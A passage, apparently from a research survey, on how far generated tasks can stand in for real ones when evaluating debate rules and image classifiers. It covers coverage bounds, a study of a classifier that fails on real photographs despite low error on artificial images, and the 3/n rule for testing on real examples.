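The researchers think a realistic distribution of networks is the most important and hardest part of the method. A scheme might do very well if arguments form tight clusters and very badly if they don't. Tuning the generator to an existing library of formal proofs introduces bias, because libraries leave out duplicate proofs and useless theorems. Without useless theorems, a scheme that rewards agents for proving anything at all would look competitive. As one remedy, the researchers suggest asking language models for many statements related to a problem, including ones that nobody would bother to publish.

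Calibration does not replace a comparison of rankings. The researchers next want to build a generated world in which debate rules rank in the same order as they do in ordinary-language debates on questions with known answers. They have not yet shown that the rankings match.

### How well a system will do in use

Of the four claims, a generated task supports a claim about accuracy in use least well. A guarantee exists only if the generator covers the real task. Suppose that the labelling rule is the same in both, and that no image is more than $C$ times as likely in the real task as in the generator. Then

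$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}} \le C\,\varepsilon_{\text{generated}}.$$

With $C = 5$, an error rate of 0.1% on generated images means an error rate of at most 0.5% on real ones. If the generator cannot produce some of the real images, no finite $C$ exists. For example, a generator of coloured shapes cannot produce X-rays, so error rates on its images put no limit on the error rate for X-rays.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, show how badly a classifier can do on real data that the generated data does not cover. They had a model describe each of 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then used four image generators to produce 32,200 artificial counterparts from the descriptions. They trained a network on the artificial images with correct labels and on the photographs with inverted labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5%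 on artificial images but as high as 99.25% on real ones, so no test on artificial images could have revealed the problem.

Such a network would have to be trained deliberately. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks of many designs in the ordinary way, on artificial images alone. Networks with fewer errors on artificial images generally had fewer on photographs too, and for the best of the four generators, the error rate on artificial images accounted for 92% of the variance in the error rate on photographs ($r^2 = 0.92$). They prove that a guarantee returns if the artificial images are close enough to the real ones and neither the classifier's output nor the true label probability can change abruptly between similar images. The outputs of ordinary networks may change somewhat gradually in this way, but why these networks do so well remains an open question.

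Even when error rates on artificial and real images are strongly correlated, a developer needs labelled real images to fit the line that converts the artificial rate into the real one. The direction of the difference is also hard to predict. All four models in the road-debris test scored lower on artificial images than on real ones, while all four detectors in the VisDrone test scored higher. In *SPBench*, every method for filling in missing traces did worse on field data than on simulated data, and every method for separating overlapping shots did better.

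A developer who wants to know how often a system will err has to test it on real examples. If the system classifies 300 labelled images without an error, the $3/n$ rule puts its error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Labelling 300 images is modest work compared with building a training set, but the images must come from the place where the system will run. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about what a model can do does not show that a test result will hold in practice. For example, some chest X-ray classifiers learned to rely on traces of the scanner, as Bell and colleagues note, and then failed at new hospitals.
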